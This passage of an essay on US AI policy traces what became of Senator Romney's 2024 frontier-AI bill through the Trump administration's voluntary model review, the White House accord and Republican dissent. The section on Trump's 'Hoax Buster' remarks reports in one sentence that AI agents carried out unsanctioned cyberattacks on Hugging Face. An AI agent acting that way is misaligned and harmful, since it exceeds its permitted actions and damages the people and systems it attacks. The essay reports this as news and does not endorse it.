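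The argument assumes that China would accept being dependent. A government that wants its own chip industry can buy Nvidia's chips to train models now and still support Huawei. The sales would then give China computing power without giving the United States much leverage. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, make a complaint similar to Romney's, writing that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

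Wilkins (2026) writes in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* that most of Congress agrees with Romney about chips, but he disagrees. He thinks "national security" is a cover for protecting America's economic dominance, and asks why the government should stop one private company from selling to another. Aaronson notes that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back tighter limits, but all four compete with Chinese AI companies and so also have a commercial interest.

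The approvals in Mast's records can hardly explain how close China already was to the United States. Those chips still hadn't shipped in May, and in June Sacks was describing an American lead of less than a year. More computing power could still help China, so Romney's worry makes more sense about future sales than about the ones in Mast's records.

### An agreement with China

An agreement that bound both the United States and China would weaken Sacks's objection, because neither would fall behind the other by testing its models. In 2023, Romney doubted that an international body was realistic. The 2024 letter called for the American framework to be a basis for coordination. It cited a British government report as a sign that allies saw the same dangers, but did not propose talks with China.

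Trump and Xi Jinping began such talks themselves. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

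According to KSL, Trump also said he had agreed to "joint guardrails" with China but did not specify any. Euronews reported the same week that he opposed a worldwide regime (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A rule about military decisions would not stop a terrorist from using a model to make a pathogen, the danger Romney had described most vividly. To prevent that, the two governments would have to agree on what developers must check before they release a model, and neither has announced anything of the kind.

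## How unusual was he among Republicans, and what became of his proposals?

Another Republican senator, Josh Hawley of Missouri, called for licensing powerful AI models before Romney did. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed it in a one-page plan in September 2023, less than two weeks before Romney's hearing. Under their plan, an independent body would have licensed companies that built the most capable general-purpose models, or systems for risky uses such as facial recognition. At his hearing, Romney asked witnesses whether licensing was a good idea, and he did not propose it himself until April 2024.

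Romney's framework was most unusual in dealing only with weapons and cyberattacks. Hawley also worked with a Democrat, Blumenthal, and they too wanted export controls aimed at China, but they also wanted a right to sue AI companies for harm and protections for children and consumers. The framework's narrow scope may have made it easier for Jerry Moran to sign, because many Republicans suspected that AI rules would become a way to police speech.

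Other Republicans working on AI in 2024 were more cautious. Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana made up half of Schumer's working group. The group's plan that May proposed spending $32 billion a year on research and left Senate committees to work out when, if ever, the government should require tests before release, a question Romney's framework had answered a month earlier. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, co-chaired a task force that published its report two days before Romney introduced his bill. The task force favored letting existing agencies deal with AI sector by sector. Gregory Allen had told Romney's subcommittee that this approach was a poor fit for general-purpose models.

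While Romney was proposing federal regulation of AI, the Republican Party as a whole was moving away from it. Its July 2024 platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, the source of the framework's size threshold.

### Fifteen days

Romney introduced the bill, which would have set up a new federal office, on 19 December 2024. The Senate had fifteen days to act on it before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, when unpassed bills lapsed. It did not act, and AGORA, a public database of AI laws, labels the bill "now defunct". Romney probably did not expect a vote, since he had already called passage unlikely in June, and a bill introduced that late mostly serves as a draft for other legislators.

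All four co-sponsors stayed in the Senate, so any of them could have reintroduced the bill. Their position was weaker, though, because Republicans now controlled both chambers and the White House, and Moran was the only Republican among them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) gave two examples of proposals for testing AI models, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. It did not mention Romney's bill, but since it did not give a full list, the omission does not prove that nobody revived the text.

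### The turn against regulation

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but "it will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators". *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reports that he also promised American AI would be free of ideological bias and complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American companies. More than 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on responsible AI at the summit, but the United States did not.

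Vance was attacking European law, which covers far more than Romney's bill would have. Someone could accept his argument against excessive regulation and still think a 90-day review of a few very large models was worth the delay, but Vance proposed no such exception.

In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and that the confusion would help China. Critics replied that Congress had passed no rules of its own, so the ban would leave AI without rules for most purposes. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Nearly every Republican senator therefore voted to let states keep enforcing their AI laws, but this does not show that they supported federal safety rules.

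In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order repeated the argument against fifty state rulebooks and said they were hardest on start-ups. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the effect depends on judges and Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department has since joined an xAI lawsuit challenging Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury also described a bipartisan draft bill, released around the start of June 2026, that would set federal rules and temporarily override some state laws.

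California and New York had meanwhile passed laws on frontier models. California's, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Romney's bill and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The order therefore put the federal government in conflict with the states that had come closest to adopting the kind of regulation Romney wanted at the federal level.

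### A review that companies may decline

In June 2026 the administration partly changed course. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, told agencies to design a way for the government to examine frontier models early. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

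Romney's bill also had the government look at a model before its release, but the differences are large:

- Developers would take part in the June review only if they chose to. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".
- The order chooses models by what they can do, not by how much computation went into training them. This avoids MIRI's objection that a fixed threshold soon misses dangerous models.
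- It covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make smallpox but was poor at hacking would not qualify, so the order leaves out the danger Romney described most vividly.

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days, the same period as Romney's bill. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Trump had been due to sign that version in late May but postponed it after objections from industry and David Sacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the final order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

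The Congressional Research Service listed three ways the voluntary scheme might fail: big developers could decline to take part, the government could define the covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find problems. It also noted that the order provided no new money. Romney's bill would have authorised $50 million.

Outsiders could not easily judge how the framework worked, because the White House kept it secret. Officials finished it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that even the list of models it covered was unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that some companies that release open models did not know whether they could submit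 them, and that some feared customers would move to closed models with a government seal of approval.

Fortune also cited a report that developers would have to keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access during the review. If that is correct, the voluntary scheme affects internal use, which the evaluation in Romney's bill did not cover.

### "I am the Hoax Buster"

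On 14 September 2026, three months after signing that order, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said it was a hoax that AI would destroy the world or that robots would march into cities, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). That summer, AI agents had carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September a former Anthropic researcher wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the heads of several leading laboratories called for a slowdown.

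He offered arguments as well as ridicule. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that he questioned why chief executives would ask for rules that could cripple their own companies, and that he said a slowdown would waste the American lead over China. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts offered an explanation for the executives' behavior, suggesting that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and with the threat that open-source AI posed to the big laboratories. Established companies can gain from costly rules, as IBM had argued about licensing, but a warning that benefits a company can still be correct.

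Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He had some evidence for this, since on 12 June the Commerce Department had used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, but Romney had warned about people misusing AI. Trump himself accepted in his June order that AI made cyberattacks a matter of national security. Someone could agree with Trump about a takeover and still support Romney's bill. Trump's own position rules the bill out, however, because he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

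### Republicans who disagreed

Hawley tried again in September 2025, when he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Energy Department test the most advanced models and would forbid developers to release one without taking part. The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as Romney's but goes further by testing for loss of control as well as misuse. Romney's bill covered only its five listed risks. In the House, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act of 2026.

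Two of the Republicans who called for federal action in September 2026 came from Romney's state, Utah. On the day of Trump's posts, Governor Spencer Cox asked Congress to require reports of safety incidents, protect employees who raise concerns and have the most advanced models independently evaluated. He also wanted to stop sales of necessary components to China, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. He said he did not want a moratorium. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) noted that other Republican governors made similar appeals alongside Democrats.

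Two days later, Senator John Curtis, who holds Romney's old seat, joined Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat who serves with him on the Senate Commerce Committee, in calling for prompt public hearings with AI developers. KSL's *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026) quotes their statement that there was "no clear partisan divide on this issue". Curtis shared Romney's wish for Congress to enact safeguards while preserving America's competitive edge, but unlike Romney, he had no bill to offer.

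Both men talked about control more than Romney had. Cox, Utah's governor, urged laboratories to make sure that a model's capability did not "outpace controllability", and Curtis, a senator from Utah, said that AI must remain "fully under human control". Cox gave the attacks on Hugging Face as his reason, rather than Romney's influence. The attacks happened long after Romney had left the Senate.

The party's leaders in Congress were less eager. In 2026 John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, said he was open to "light touch" regulation. Asked two days later whether there would be a hearing or a bill, he replied, "Remains to be seen." He expected committees to discuss Congress's role and "what the real threat looks like, how serious it is", a question Romney thought he had answered in 2023. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, had said that safety was primarily the companies'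 responsibility.

### The bill and the arrangements of December 2026

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary, although it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

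The table sets the main parts of Romney's bill, and the outside audits that MIRI had wanted in it, against the nearest federal arrangement.

| Measure | Romney's bill | December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer must run a government-designed test for five risks; government may review the results | Developer may give the government up to 30 days' access; cyber capabilities only | Voluntary commitment, under an executive order |
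| Security standards for developers | Compulsory, with fines | Reported conditions for models that companies submit for review | Voluntary commitment; no binding federal standard |
| Outside audits | Not required | Promised in the White House accord | Voluntary commitment |
| Power to block a release | Government may prohibit a model after a review | No general power; one order under export-control law against two released models | Executive action in one case; otherwise absent |

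Audits are the only item on which the companies have promised more than Romney would have required, but so far they are just a promise. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies have until 31 December to hire auditors, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed the accord but called it only "a start".

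The power to block a release is harder to classify. In its letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its two models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). In practice, the government withdrew two models from the market without any new law. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority "plausible" but the facts "murky".

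This power is in some ways stronger than the one Romney proposed. The department used it on models already on the market, whereas Romney's office could not have reconsidered a model it had allowed, though the developer of a prohibited model could have asked for a second review. The department's power also reached foreigners living in the United States, whom his bill would have counted as "United States persons". But Romney's office would have had to explain each prohibition to the developer, who could have appealed. The government did not publish its order to Anthropic, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, so companies have little information for predicting which models it will stop.

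The episode may also put pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary review. A developer that saw a rival lose two products overnight has good reason to show the government its next model before releasing it. Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' compliance.

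None of this shows that Romney influenced the administration. The June order does not mention him or his bill. The Congressional Research Service compares some of the June order's tasks to those in Biden's order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Romney and his colleagues drew on Biden's order when they wrote their framework six months later, so the similarities between his bill and Trump's review may come from that order.
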